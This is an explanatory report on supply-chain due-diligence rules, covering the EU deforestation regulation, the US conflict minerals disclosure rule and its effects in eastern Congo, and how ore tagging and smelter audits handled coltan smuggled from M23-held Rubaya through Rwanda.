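Authorities in each member state must check a minimum share of companies every year, and that share depends on how the Commission classifies the country of production.

| Risk class | Minimum yearly checks | What the importer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% of companies | Collect the information, including coordinates, and rule out mixing and evasion; no full risk assessment unless there are signs of a breach |
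| Standard | 3% of companies | Collect the information, assess the risk and reduce it if necessary |
| High | 9% of companies and 9% of the quantity of each product | The same as for standard risk |

The percentages apply separately to each commodity. They cover importers and other companies that first place goods on the market, as well as large companies that buy the goods later.

The classes are based mainly on how fast a country is losing forest, how fast its farmland is expanding and how its production is changing. They measure the risk of deforestation, not of illegality. A country with stable forest cover but corrupt logging permits could therefore count as low risk, and importers of its timber would face lighter obligations and fewer checks. The Commission may take weak law enforcement into account when it classifies a country, but it doesn't have to.

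If authorities chose companies at random and checked 3% a year, each company could expect a check about once every 33 years. Authorities are supposed to select companies by risk, so those with a bad record should get more frequent checks, usually without warning. But a check counts towards the quota once officials have examined the company's procedures and its documents for a specific product. Satellite images, laboratory tests and field visits are optional. An authority could therefore meet its targets every year without comparing any plots with satellite images, even though documents are the easiest evidence for launderers to prepare.

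Outsiders may make up for some of this. Anyone can send an authority a "substantiated concern", a complaint based on verifiable information, and the authority must assess it impartially and without undue delay. Member states must protect the complainant's identity. The procedure gives campaigners a formal role, whereas under the Lacey Act groups such as the Environmental Investigation Agency had to persuade prosecutors to take an interest. Member states must also publish the number and results of their checks every April, so figures for 2027, the first full year, should appear in April 2028.

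Each member state must set its maximum fine for companies at 4% or more of their yearly EU turnover. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum would be at least €20 million, compared with $200,000 for a company that fails to take due care under the Lacey Act. National authorities can still impose much smaller fines. They can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them, exclude a company from public contracts for up to a year or, after serious or repeated breaches, temporarily ban it from selling the goods.

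### Two postponements and lighter duties

The regulation was due to apply from the end of 2024. The EU postponed it by a year in December 2024, and by another year in December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*, the second delay was meant to give businesses time to prepare and officials time to improve the IT systems. New forecasts had shown that the database would receive far more traffic than its designers had expected. Abnett (2026), in *EU adds some palm oil products to deforestation law, removes leather*, attributes the two years of delay to opposition from Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. The amendment itself cites complaints from trading partners and worries about European competitiveness.

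Lawmakers used the second delay to reduce the load on the database by requiring less of companies further down the chain. Under the original regulation, a large roaster that bought the Hamburg importer's coffee would have had to make sure that the importer had investigated properly, file its own statement and share responsibility for the goods. Under the amendment, the roaster only has to keep the importer's reference number and the names and addresses of its own suppliers and customers. A supermarket that buys from the roaster does not need the reference number.

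An inspector who suspects a packet of coffee in a supermarket would therefore have to go to the roaster and then the importer before finding the plot of land where the coffee was grown. This works if every company keeps honest records, but one missing or false record can end the search. However, large companies that learn of a substantiated concern before selling the goods must verify that someone exercised due diligence.

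The Commission's May 2026 guidance makes missing reference numbers less noticeable. According to Hogan Lovells, a company that acts in good faith and receives no number may presume that its supplier was not responsible for filing a statement. This spares shops much needless correspondence. But an importer that never filed a required statement can also send no number, and its customer has little reason to object.

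The amendment also created a simpler procedure for small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods directly on the EU market or export them from the EU. They file one declaration instead of repeated statements, and may give a postal address instead of coordinates if it clearly corresponds to the land. The declaration includes a one-off estimate of yearly output. Forest owners who overstate it could use the surplus to pass off someone else's timber as their own, as a mine could with spare tags. The review due by June 2030 must consider whether small producers are helping others evade the rules.

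On 4 May 2026 the Commission published a further package of guidance, IT changes and proposals on which products to cover. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation* reports the Commission's estimate that all the changes since 2023 will cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75% compared with the original law. The Commission had an interest in showing that it had listened to business, and nobody can yet check the forecast against actual costs. Part of the saving comes from checks that companies no longer have to make.

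The package did not include a third postponement. Large and medium-sized companies, and small ones that deal in timber, must comply from 30 December 2026. Most other small companies have until 30 June 2027. The December date still stood at the end of October, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026).

### Objections from producers and industry

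Producer governments object mainly to the cost. Abnett reports that Brazil, Indonesia and the United States consider compliance expensive and harmful to their exports. They also have reason to resent the cut-off date, because it bars goods produced on land that they legally allowed farmers to clear.

The United States has made a more specific request. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *European Commission Issues EU Deforestation Regulation Simplification Package* (2026) quotes the US Department of Agriculture's complaint that producers in negligible-risk countries still have to provide statements and "onerous geolocation data". Mapping every farm in a country with hardly any deforestation will reveal very few breaches, but exempting the country would give launderers a reason to claim it as the origin of their goods. Someone could ship soy from newly cleared land through its ports and declare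 it as local, and without coordinates an inspector would have no declared farm to check.

Smallholders have a stronger case, since the cost of mapping and paperwork depends more on the number of farms than on the size of the harvest. An importer that buys 18 tonnes of coffee from one 30-hectare estate collects a single polygon, while one that buys the same amount from 30 families collects 30 sets of coordinates and documents. A mistake by one family could make the whole mixed consignment unsaleable. The regulation suggests, but doesn't require, that importers help small farmers comply, and importers can buy elsewhere instead. The relief for small producers also does little for a farmer who sells through an exporter, because the importer remains responsible and still needs the coordinates. Lawmakers put off assessing the effect on smallholders until the 2030 review, by which time some farmers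 may already have lost their buyers.

Some industries have asked to be exempted. Leather companies argued that hides are a by-product of meat and do not encourage ranchers to clear land. Environmental groups wanted leather to stay on the list of regulated products, but the Commission removed it in July 2026, and the change has since become official, according to Eco-Business' *After EU deforestation exemption, leather industry seeks to rebuild trust*. The industry is probably right that few people raise cattle mainly for their hides, but ranchers still earn something from each one, and the EU will now accept hides from cattle whose beef it bans. The July decision also removed retreaded tyres and car seats from the list, and added palm oil derivatives used in products such as paints and medicines.

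### The environmental case

Supporters argue that Europe buys enough of these commodities to affect deforestation. Zantow (2026), in *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World*, calls the EU a major source of the demand that drives farmers to clear tropical forest. She argues that the regulation could reduce forest loss by focusing on the goods and countries most closely linked to that demand.

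Campaigners differ over whether the current text is good enough. The World Resources Institute welcomed the May package as practical in *European Commission Delivers Clear Plan to Advance EUDR Implementation* (2026), and stressed that it left the core of the law unchanged. Two days later Human Rights Watch urged the Commission to revise the text, according to JURIST's *Rights group calls on European Commission to revise anti-deforestation regulation* (2026).

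The Commission says the regulation is already leading companies to invest in tracing their supplies. That is plausible, because importers cannot map thousands of farms in the last month before a deadline. But better tracing does not necessarily mean that farmers clear less forest, since an exporter can send coffee from old farms to Europe and the rest to other buyers, as Chinese factories could with their legal and illegal oak. The 2030 review must cover changes in trade patterns that might indicate evasion. This sorting is legal, however, and measuring its effect would also require data on exports to the rest of the world.

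## US disclosure rules for conflict minerals

If a company discovers that its purchases supported fighting in Congo, the US disclosure rule on conflict minerals only requires it to report this, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The rule never blocks a sale, unlike the EU's deforestation regulation.

The rule comes from Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed in July 2010. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were taxing and extorting miners. Barney Frank, a sponsor of the section, wanted to "cut off funding to people who kill people". Congress hoped that publicity would make companies demand minerals that did not fund these groups.

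The US disclosure rules cover gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten (the "3T" minerals) from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the nine countries that border it, including Rwanda, Uganda and Burundi. Electronics makers use tin in solder and tantalum in capacitors.

### From inquiry to report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed the first reports under it in 2014. The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded shares. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure.

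Suppose a listed company sells headphones. They need solder to work, and solder contains tin, so the company must make a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". The SEC doesn't prescribe a method but expects good faith. In practice the company surveys its suppliers, who survey theirs, until one of them identifies the smelter. If the company has no reason to believe that the tin came from the ten countries, or if the tin is recycled, it says so in a short form and doesn't have to investigate further.

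Otherwise the company must conduct due diligence on the tin's source and chain of custody, and on whether the tin benefited armed groups. It must describe this work in a longer conflict minerals report, unless the due diligence shows that the tin came from elsewhere or from scrap.

The SEC originally also required companies to list products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'", in the report and on their websites. The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In April 2014 an appeals court upheld most of the rule but held that forcing companies to make this statement violated their right to free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". Companies could therefore avoid the cost of an audit by not making that claim. Of the 1,017 companies that filed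 in 2023, only seven submitted an audit.

After the final judgment in 2017, SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped due diligence and reported only on their initial inquiry. This guidance does not bind the commission, which could still enforce the full rule. But Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026*, a law-firm note, reports no notable regulatory change since then. Companies still had to file by 1 June 2026, but for nine years they have in practice been free to skip the most important question, whether a militia profited. Some large companies still address it, such as Apple, whose filing for 2025, reported by 9to5Mac, describes its due diligence.

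### The OECD's five steps and the EU regulation

Companies that do carry out due diligence must follow a recognised framework, and nearly all of them use the guidance of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It has five steps:

1. Set up management systems for the task.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Design and carry out a plan to deal with those risks.
4. Have independent auditors check the due diligence of smelters and refiners.
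5. Report on the results every year.

The fourth step makes the scheme practical. A headphone maker cannot visit thousands of mines, but a fairly small number of smelters and refiners process the world's supply.

The EU's 2017 conflict minerals regulation, which took effect in January 2021, requires importers of the same four metals to meet the OECD standards. These importers are usually much closer to the smelter than a headphone maker is. The regulation also covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas worldwide, so a smuggler gains less by moving ore out of Central Africa and relabelling it.

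### What companies could find out

GAO estimated the results from random samples of filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The due diligence figure for 2015 comes from GAO (2016), and the figure for 2022 comes from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings.

| Year of filing | Companies that filed | Reached a preliminary view on origin | Could not determine origin after due diligence |
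|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 53% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 62% |

The results of the initial inquiries improved, but the due diligence results show no clear trend. Even the positive answers are vague, because a company counts as having a view on origin if it says that its minerals may have come from one of the ten countries, without naming a mine. In 2023, no company in the sample could rule out the region as a source after due diligence.

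About 97% of the companies that did due diligence in 2015 could not tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. By 2023, 15% said they could, and all of them reported that no armed group had benefited. This may be because clean supply chains are easier to investigate, but a company that suspected a link to an armed group also had good reason to report that it could not tell.

Much of the difficulty comes from the surveys. The headphone maker may ask about one cable and receive a list of every smelter that its supplier uses for any product. Some audit programmes publish only a combined list of the countries that supply all their smelters, because smelters treat their sources as trade secrets. The company may therefore know only that its tin came from one of 60 smelters, some of which buy from Rwanda. In 2023 an estimated 43% of companies also complained of incomplete or inaccurate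 answers.

The number of filings fell by almost a quarter between 2014 and 2022. Mergers explain some of the drop, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies saw little risk of punishment for not filing.

### The boycott and infant deaths

The law affected eastern Congo long before any company filed a report. *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) reports that many US companies stopped buying 3T minerals from the whole region instead of trying to distinguish between mines. In September 2010 the Congolese president banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces, probably in response to the law. The ban ended in March 2011, but on 1 April a coalition of large electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict.

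Before the law, an estimated 710,000 to 860,000 people worked as small-scale miners in the five eastern provinces. The study tested whether the loss of this trade harmed miners' children born between 2007 and 2012. It used a 2013–14 survey in which mothers listed all their children's births and deaths.

The researchers focused on villages within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine in the targeted zone. To help remove the effect of world metal prices, they compared the change in infant deaths there with the change in villages near 3T mines outside the zone, where miners could still sell. They also compared it with the change in villages inside the zone but further from a mine, to help remove the effects of war or disease across the zone.

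By one estimate, the policy raised deaths in the first year of life from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. Families near the affected mines also seem to have bought fewer health goods, such as bed nets. Infant deaths did not rise near gold mines, where work continued, but they did rise near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that no armed group had controlled. The boycott therefore also hurt communities that were not funding armed groups.

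By the study's estimate, less fighting would have offset the extra deaths only if there had been 116 fewer violent events around a village during a child's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample lived near that much violence to begin with. This comparison ignores any benefit to adults or older children, but it shows how large the economic loss probably was.

The size of the estimate is somewhat uncertain. To protect the mothers' privacy, the survey moved each village's recorded location by up to 10 kilometres, which makes it harder to distinguish nearby villages from distant ones. The study also treats the US law, the Congolese ban and the electronics boycott as one policy, and it does not cover children born after 2012. But the pattern across villages is hard to explain without a large loss of mining income.

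### Did the law reduce violence?

Dominic Parker also published a study of violence with Bryan Vadheim in 2017, and Nik Stoop and colleagues published another in 2018. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) widened the comparison to neighbouring countries. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened once companies began to file. GAO ran its own analysis and summarised the other studies.

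| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Looting, battles and attacks on civilians, up to 2012 | Targeted territories and others in the eastern DRC | More looting and attacks on civilians; battles more likely where there was gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | Looting, battles and attacks on civilians | Parts of the DRC with different mines | All three increased in territories with an average number of gold mines |
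| Bloem | Battles, riots and attacks on civilians, up to 2016 | Whole countries covered by the law | Chance of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled; no fall across the covered countries as a group |
| Baik and colleagues | Conflict after filing began in 2014 | Territories with different numbers of mines | Less likely around 3T mines, more likely around gold mines |
| GAO | Violent events, July 2004 to December 2022 | Targeted territories and others in the eastern DRC | No overall fall; violence in a given month 43–95% more likely in the average targeted territory with gold mines |

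A law against conflict minerals could plausibly increase violence for several reasons. An armed group that taxes a mine every week has an interest in keeping the miners at work and fairly safe. If buyers disappear, the group loses this tax and may earn more by looting. Unemployed miners are also easier to recruit. Bloem found that the number of workers at 3T mines fell by 42–51%.

Armed groups could also turn to gold. The law covers gold, but most Congolese gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, who do not report to the SEC. It is also valuable for its weight and easy to smelt near the mine, so smugglers can hide its origin early. Around 98% of the gold mined in the eastern DRC left through unofficial channels both before and after the law.

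### Why the studies disagree

The move to gold accounts for part of the disagreement. If a militia leaves a tin mine and takes over a gold mine in the next territory, a study of tin areas will show an improvement, a study of gold areas will show a worsening, and a study of the whole region may show no change. Baik and colleagues found both the improvement in tin areas and the worsening in gold areas. GAO generally did not find less violence around 3T mines, though it did in the territories with the fewest and the most of them.

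If the militia crosses into a territory that the study uses for comparison, violence rises there and the targeted area looks better than it should. Bloem argues that earlier studies may have understated the harm for this reason.

Another problem is that several studies define the targeted area partly by the three provinces where the Congolese ban applied, so they cannot separate the effect of the US law from that of the ban. If the law caused the ban, as some researchers believe, the combined effect is the right one to measure, but it is little help in predicting what disclosure would do without a ban. GAO also counts from July 2010, two years before the SEC adopted its rule, and the SEC objected that GAO was blaming the rule for effects of the Act.

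The period a study covers also affects what it measures. A study that ends in 2012 mostly captures the ban and the boycott, when official 3T exports from the targeted area collapsed. Baik and colleagues measured the change from 2014, by which time companies were filing disclosures and mineral tracing schemes were spreading. GAO's data run to 2022 and include much heavier fighting. Battles in the eastern DRC rose from 277 in 2016 to 1,450 in 2021, partly because new armed groups emerged and alliances shifted. GAO tested a shorter period and found much the same result, but the SEC still considered the analysis flawed and objected to its causal claims.

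The evidence of early harm is fairly strong, and several studies covering different periods found that violence increased around gold mines. The later improvement around 3T mines is plausible but less certain. None of the studies found that the law made the eastern DRC as a whole more peaceful.

### Did the law drive buyers away or force reform?

The chairman and vice-chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump on 2 June to ask him to end, revise or waive the disclosure requirements. They argue that American and allied companies left Central Africa to avoid the legal and reputational risk, and that China gained influence as a result. They quote a Rwandan mining minister, who told Congress in 2015 that the market had become "Africa-free" rather than "conflict-free". They also cite an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff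 hours on compliance by 2015. That is more than half a million dollars for each company filing at the time.

The early boycott supports their argument. Parker and colleagues note that some Chinese companies kept buying 3T minerals from the region, at heavily discounted prices. Even miners at pits where no militia had ever been present lost their better-paying customers, because few miners could prove where their ore came from.

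But the filings do not suggest that US companies have avoided the region completely. The share that said their minerals might have come from there rose from 29% in 2015 to 47% in 2023. Some of this increase may reflect better information rather than more purchases, but the share should have fallen if the market had become "Africa-free".

Supporters reply that the law created new pressure for reform. People in the industry told GAO that it gave manufacturers a reason to demand proof from suppliers and to consider dropping those that refused. Industry groups developed schemes that tag bags of ore at the mine. A 2017 State Department cable credited such schemes with reforms that reduced armed groups' presence around 3T mines. Baik and colleagues found that greater public attention to the filings led to more responsible sourcing, and that demand for metal from certified smelters rose after the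 law took effect.

Researchers from IPIS, the Belgian group that also monitors the diamond trade, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between January 2021 and April 2023. Armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfered at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) mines and 55% of the gold mines. The difference fits the account of the law's supporters, although gold would attract more interference even without the law.

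Both sides may be right about different years. Buyers demanded proof before most mines could provide it, and miners suffered until tracing schemes reached them. A slower start might have spared many families hardship, but the industry would have had less reason to pay for tracing if it had not risked losing customers.

The law lets the President end the requirements once armed groups are no longer directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. That would be hard to claim, since IPIS found armed groups at 29% of the mines it visited. Revising or waiving the requirements takes only a finding that this serves national security, and the committee leaders have asked for this as a fallback. Congress could also repeal the section. A House committee approved a repeal bill 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026), but as of June the full House had not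 voted on it and the rule was still in force.

Repeal would save companies the cost of filing but might change little else for those whose customers already demand responsible sourcing. It could affect smelters more. Some smelters already argue that they do not need audits because many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule, and after repeal they could say the same of every US customer.

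## Tagging and smelter audits for Congolese and Rwandan minerals

Many manufacturers that report under the US disclosure law rely on numbered tags on bags of ore and audits of smelters. The hardest test of both controls began in April 2024, when the rebel group M23 captured the mines around Rubaya, a town in the eastern DRC. These mines supply about 15% of the world's tantalum, which comes from an ore called coltan. UN experts say Rwanda's army supports M23, which Rwanda denies.

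### From a Rwandan mine to the smelter

Under ITSCI, an industry scheme set up in 2010, an official from Rwanda's mining board attaches a uniquely numbered tag to each bag of coltan a miner fills. The tags work as a quota because officials receive new ones every two weeks, in quantities that depend on what each mine could plausibly produce (ITSCI, 2026).

An exporter in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, buys the bag and usually has a laboratory measure the ore's tantalum content. The coltan then goes by road to a port in Tanzania or Kenya. Most exporters sell to a trading company in a hub such as the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong, which sells to a smelter, usually in China.

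ITSCI also records "incidents", such as a mine delivering more ore than it could have dug, and can suspend companies that fail to investigate their suppliers. But it does not certify the ore, and its members remain responsible for what they buy.

Smelters are the second control point. They are few, and they are the last companies that can match ore to a tag, because they usually mix ores from different countries. According to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), eight smelters processed most of the coltan that Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. The leading audit programme belongs to an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI). Its auditors examine a smelter's due diligence and its purchase records, which can include thousands of transactions.

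The European Commission recognised the programme under the EU's conflict minerals regulation on 16 October 2025, according to Linklaters' *EU formally recognises first supply chain due diligence scheme*. Importers can now use a smelter's pass to help meet their own duties under the regulation, but they are still responsible for complying.

The companies under scrutiny helped run the tagging scheme, ITSCI. Traxys, a large metals trader based in Luxembourg, and two major smelters helped create it, and a tantalum trade association jointly oversaw it. Global Witness wants a governing structure that separates ITSCI's members from its investigations. ITSCI replies that an independent non-profit organisation has run the scheme since 1 May 2026.

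### The same journey from Rubaya

ITSCI stopped tagging ore in Rubaya in December 2023, as armed groups fought over the area. A bag of coltan from there can therefore have an ITSCI tag only if someone lies about its origin.

M23 is the first to make money from the bag, by taxing it. *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2024), by De Groof, Ndour and colleagues, the UN Security Council's experts on the DRC, puts the tax at $7 per kilogram of coltan. Traders told Global Witness that they have to show a tax receipt at M23's roadblocks. At first the rebels doubled diggers' wages to keep them at work, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report*. Amnesty International later documented forced labour at Rubaya and the killing of 18 miners there and at a gold mine, according to allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked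 Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026).

In 2024, traders unloaded the coltan at Kibumba, near the border, and trucks from Rwanda collected it. M23 forced local people to widen the roads for the trucks. After M23 took Goma in January 2025, much of the trade moved to the city's main border crossing, where Global Witness saw Rwandan officials recording coltan from the DRC. In the last week of March 2025, 195 tonnes of 3T minerals crossed from Goma into Rwanda, according to UN experts cited in Swissinfo's *UN experts warn Congo's conflict minerals slipping into global market* (2025).

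Traders take most of the coltan to Kigali, where companies often mix it with Rwandan ore. Four traders told Global Witness that exporters in the ITSCI scheme had tagged their smuggled coltan, but by different methods. One said that the exporting company attached the tags itself, although only government officials may do this. Another said he could phone the mining authorities and get as many tags as he needed, and a third said he collected his at Kibumba, before the coltan left the DRC.

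ITSCI denies that Rwandan officials have unlimited tags, citing the fortnightly quotas. That may be true, but officials could still give a favoured smuggler all the tags he needs if the quotas exceed what the mines produce. In 2025, ITSCI itself recorded 184 incidents involving implausible volumes or possible misuse of tags, 44 of them at the highest level of risk.

### How much coltan, and how much money for M23?

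The most widely quoted estimate is that M23 controlled a trade of about 120 tonnes of coltan a month and earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing it. De Groof and her colleagues based the tonnage on witnesses who saw convoys leave Rubaya twice a week between mid-May and late October 2024. Each convoy had four or five vehicles, which could carry up to five tonnes apiece. Full loads would have totaled 170 to 220 tonnes a month, so the estimate of 120 tonnes means the average vehicle carried about three tonnes. At $7 per kilogram, the tax on 120 tonnes comes to $840,000.

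Press reports often gave a different number. Reuters, in a story carried by Mining Weekly, wrote that the rebels had fraudulently exported "at least 150 metric tons" to Rwanda in 2024. This figure comes from the summary of the same UN report, where it is a minimum total for the coltan that entered Rwanda and mixed with local ore. The 120 tonnes is a monthly rate for coltan leaving Rubaya, which would add up to about 660 tonnes over the five and a half months that the witnesses covered. The two figures are consistent, but anyone who takes 150 tonnes as the year's total will greatly underestimate the trade.

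The estimate of the rebels' income is less certain. In September 2024 the UN's own figure was only $300,000 a month, according to *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area* (Banchereau, 2024). Global Witness also found that only $4 of the $7 goes to M23 and the other $3 to the Rwandan government. If that split already applied in 2024, M23's share of the tax on 120 tonnes was $480,000.

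Global Witness estimates that smugglers took at least 1,400 tonnes to Rwanda in the first year after M23's takeover. That is almost exactly 120 tonnes a month for 12 months, so the estimate probably relies on the same convoy sightings and should not count as separate confirmation.

### Can Rwanda's mines produce what it exports?

Rwanda mines coltan, so its exports alone don't show that any of the coltan came from Congo. They have to be compared with how much Rwanda's mines could supply. The table compares what Rwanda's central bank recorded with what ITSCI tagged and what other countries reported buying.

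| Year | Coltan exports, central bank | Exports with ITSCI tags | Imports reported by other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,046 t | – | – |
| 2023 | 2,070 t | 2,021 t | – |
| 2024 | 2,384 t | 2,354 t | over 2,900 t |
| 2025 | 2,743 t | 2,038 t | 3,264 t |

Global Witness reported these central bank figures. ITSCI, also using the bank's data, gives a smaller increase for 2025, which would put exports at about 2,600 tonnes. By either account, exports more than doubled in four years.

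Independent estimates of production are much lower. Swissinfo put Rwanda's official output in 2024 at 350 tonnes of tantalum and its exports at about 715 tonnes. (These figures are much lower than those in the table, apparently because they count the metal in the ore.) For the Reuters investigation *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*, Levinson, Lewis and colleagues (2025) spoke to 11 mining experts and geologists who work in the region. All said that Rwanda exports far more coltan than it produces.

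The Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, declared that the country produced 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T minerals a year. The UN experts concluded that the authorities had inflated production figures to disguise smuggled ore, because the claim conflicted with data from the national statistics institute, geological studies and ITSCI's records (Marks and Kavanagh, 2025, *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*). Even the declared output was lower than the 3T exports recorded by the central bank, which were almost 10,000 tonnes in 2024 and 13,295 tonnes in 2025.

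The gap is also visible at individual companies. Boss Mining Solution, a Rwandan exporter, shipped at least 150 tonnes of coltan in 2024. An employee told Reuters that a sister company's two mines produced 18 tonnes a month, or 216 tonnes a year, which would more than cover those exports. But a Thai smelter's 2018 audit of one of those mines recorded only 2.3 tonnes a month, or about 28 tonnes a year. The mine may have grown since, and Reuters could not verify its current output. A buyer who had seen the 2018 audit would still have had good reason to visit the mine.

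ITSCI denies that smuggling explains all of the growth, and says there is documented investment in Rwandan mines. It also told Global Witness that the UN's estimate of 120 tonnes a month was questionable, because tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024, whereas about 900 tonnes would have left Rubaya between mid-May and December at the UN's rate. Global Witness answers that Rwanda was already exporting a lot of smuggled coltan before M23 took the mines, so not all of the ore from Rubaya showed up as an increase. Some may also have left Rwanda unrecorded. Other countries reported buying over 500 tonnes more than Rwanda said it sold, though such mismatches are common in international trade data.

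Given the figures in the table, ITSCI would find it hard to deny any part in the laundering in 2024. Its tags were on 99% of recorded exports that year, so any smuggled coltan among them beyond about 30 tonnes must have had an ITSCI tag. ITSCI has a stronger case for 2025, when its tagged exports fell by 316 tonnes while other countries' imports from Rwanda rose by 355 tonnes.

### Who bought the smuggled coltan

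In 2025, UN experts named Boss Mining as a buyer of looted minerals. According to Levinson and colleagues, it was the first company the UN had publicly linked to such minerals since M23 seized Rubaya. Its managing director, Eddy Habimana, said the company had never bought coltan from Rubaya.

Global Witness then spent a year investigating the rest of the trade. It used customs records to identify the main exporters and buyers, and interviewed more than 70 people, including smugglers. Seven companies shipped almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought smuggled coltan from Rubaya. The same companies also sold Rwandan ore, so the 85% figure is not an estimate of how much coltan was smuggled.

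The evidence against the five varies a lot:

| Exporter | Main evidence that it bought coltan from Rubaya |
|---|---|
| African Panther Resources | Five traders said they had sold it coltan |
| Kanzamin | Four traders and an employee, who said the company had a small laboratory in Rubaya |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two smugglers said they sold to it regularly |
| Boss Mining Solution | One trader, as well as the UN experts' finding |
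| Sunrise Metal Company | It offered to buy from a researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya, and to help with the border crossing |

The evidence against Sunrise shows it was willing to buy smuggled coltan, but not that it did. Global Witness lists Sunrise among the five companies with direct evidence against them, but elsewhere in the report only "suspects" it. The evidence against the other four depends on the word of anonymous smugglers, who might exaggerate or want to harm a buyer. Exaggeration or malice is unlikely to explain all of the claims, at least for Kanzamin and African Panther, because there are so many separate accounts.

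ITSCI objects that Global Witness did not link any particular shipment to the financing of the conflict. This is a weakness, but such proof is very hard to obtain because exporters mix the ore and Rwanda does not publish output for each mine. When Global Witness asked ITSCI for its own records of mine output and sales, ITSCI refused because they were confidential.

### Why the audits found nothing

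All eight smelters passed an RMI audit in 2024 or 2025. Global Witness believes that at least four of them, three in China and one in Kazakhstan, had probably processed coltan linked to the conflict.

Audits can miss fraud partly because each auditor sees only one smelter's purchases. Suppose a Rwandan mine produces five tonnes a month, and its owner sells five tonnes a month on paper to each of three smelters. Each auditor compares five tonnes of purchases with a mine that can produce five tonnes, and finds nothing wrong. Only someone who adds up all three smelters' purchases would see the fraud. Lumber Liquidators could have detected its overused logging permit from its own purchases, but here no single buyer has enough of the records. According to Global Witness, smelters and auditors usually do not know who else buys from a mine, or how much.

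The audits also cannot detect a false origin recorded at the start of the chain, so a bag from Rubaya with a genuine Rwandan tag will look correct to an auditor in China. Some audits apparently missed even the country of export. RMI's reports indicated that two of the Chinese smelters did not buy from high-risk areas, although Global Witness had trade data showing that they bought coltan from Rwanda during the period under review. RMI answered that ore can spend a long time in transit or storage, in at least one case more than 12 months, so a shipment from 2024 might not be reviewed until 2026. That could explain some of the discrepancies, but RMI would not say which shipment it meant.

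Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026) argues that isolated shipping records cannot show where material came from or when it was mined. This is true, but the same problem limits RMI's auditors, who must also infer origin from documents. RMI called it "unfounded" to claim that its audits cannot ensure that smelters are conflict-free. Yet its own standard for tin and tantalum, which ITSCI quotes, states that the process does not determine whether a smelter's material is conflict-free.

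RMI says it has given smelters and auditors more guidance and training, and has begun to discuss how it could use wider trade data. Such data could help with the problem of the three smelters if it identified the mines. Campaigning groups had asked RMI in April to require more openness from companies (Human Rights Watch, *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency*, 2026).

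### Suspended exporters and rival tags

ITSCI has suspended six exporters in Rwanda, but not always for long. African Panther's suspension lasted from March to June 2025, and ITSCI did not tell Global Witness why the suspension ended. Kanzamin stopped exporting for half a year after a series of incidents, one at the highest level, but ITSCI did not suspend it. The company resumed exports in July 2025 and, according to traders, kept buying from Rubaya.

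A suspended exporter can also switch to another tagging scheme. ITSCI suspended Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and the company began working with ITSCI's competitor, Better Mining, the same month. Sunrise stopped exporting after its suspension in April 2025. A new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, then began supplying three of Sunrise's former customers. The new company lists the same address as Sunrise in its corporate documents, and it joined Better Mining in April 2025.

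Better Mining denies having tagged coltan linked to the conflict. It says it controls its tags, monitors mines and has outside auditors, and that Global Witness has not shown that any such coltan entered its system. Outsiders can check less about Better Mining than about ITSCI, because Better Mining does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds. ITSCI has heard that other schemes' tags may be available in unlimited amounts, but it competes with those schemes and gives no evidence.

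Even if two competing schemes are both careful, a mine that digs five tonnes a month could get tags for five tonnes from each and use the second set on smuggled ore. ITSCI recognised this risk in 2025 and stopped giving tags to several mining companies that used more than one scheme until they agreed on controls. To close the gap completely, the schemes would have to share their figures for each mine.

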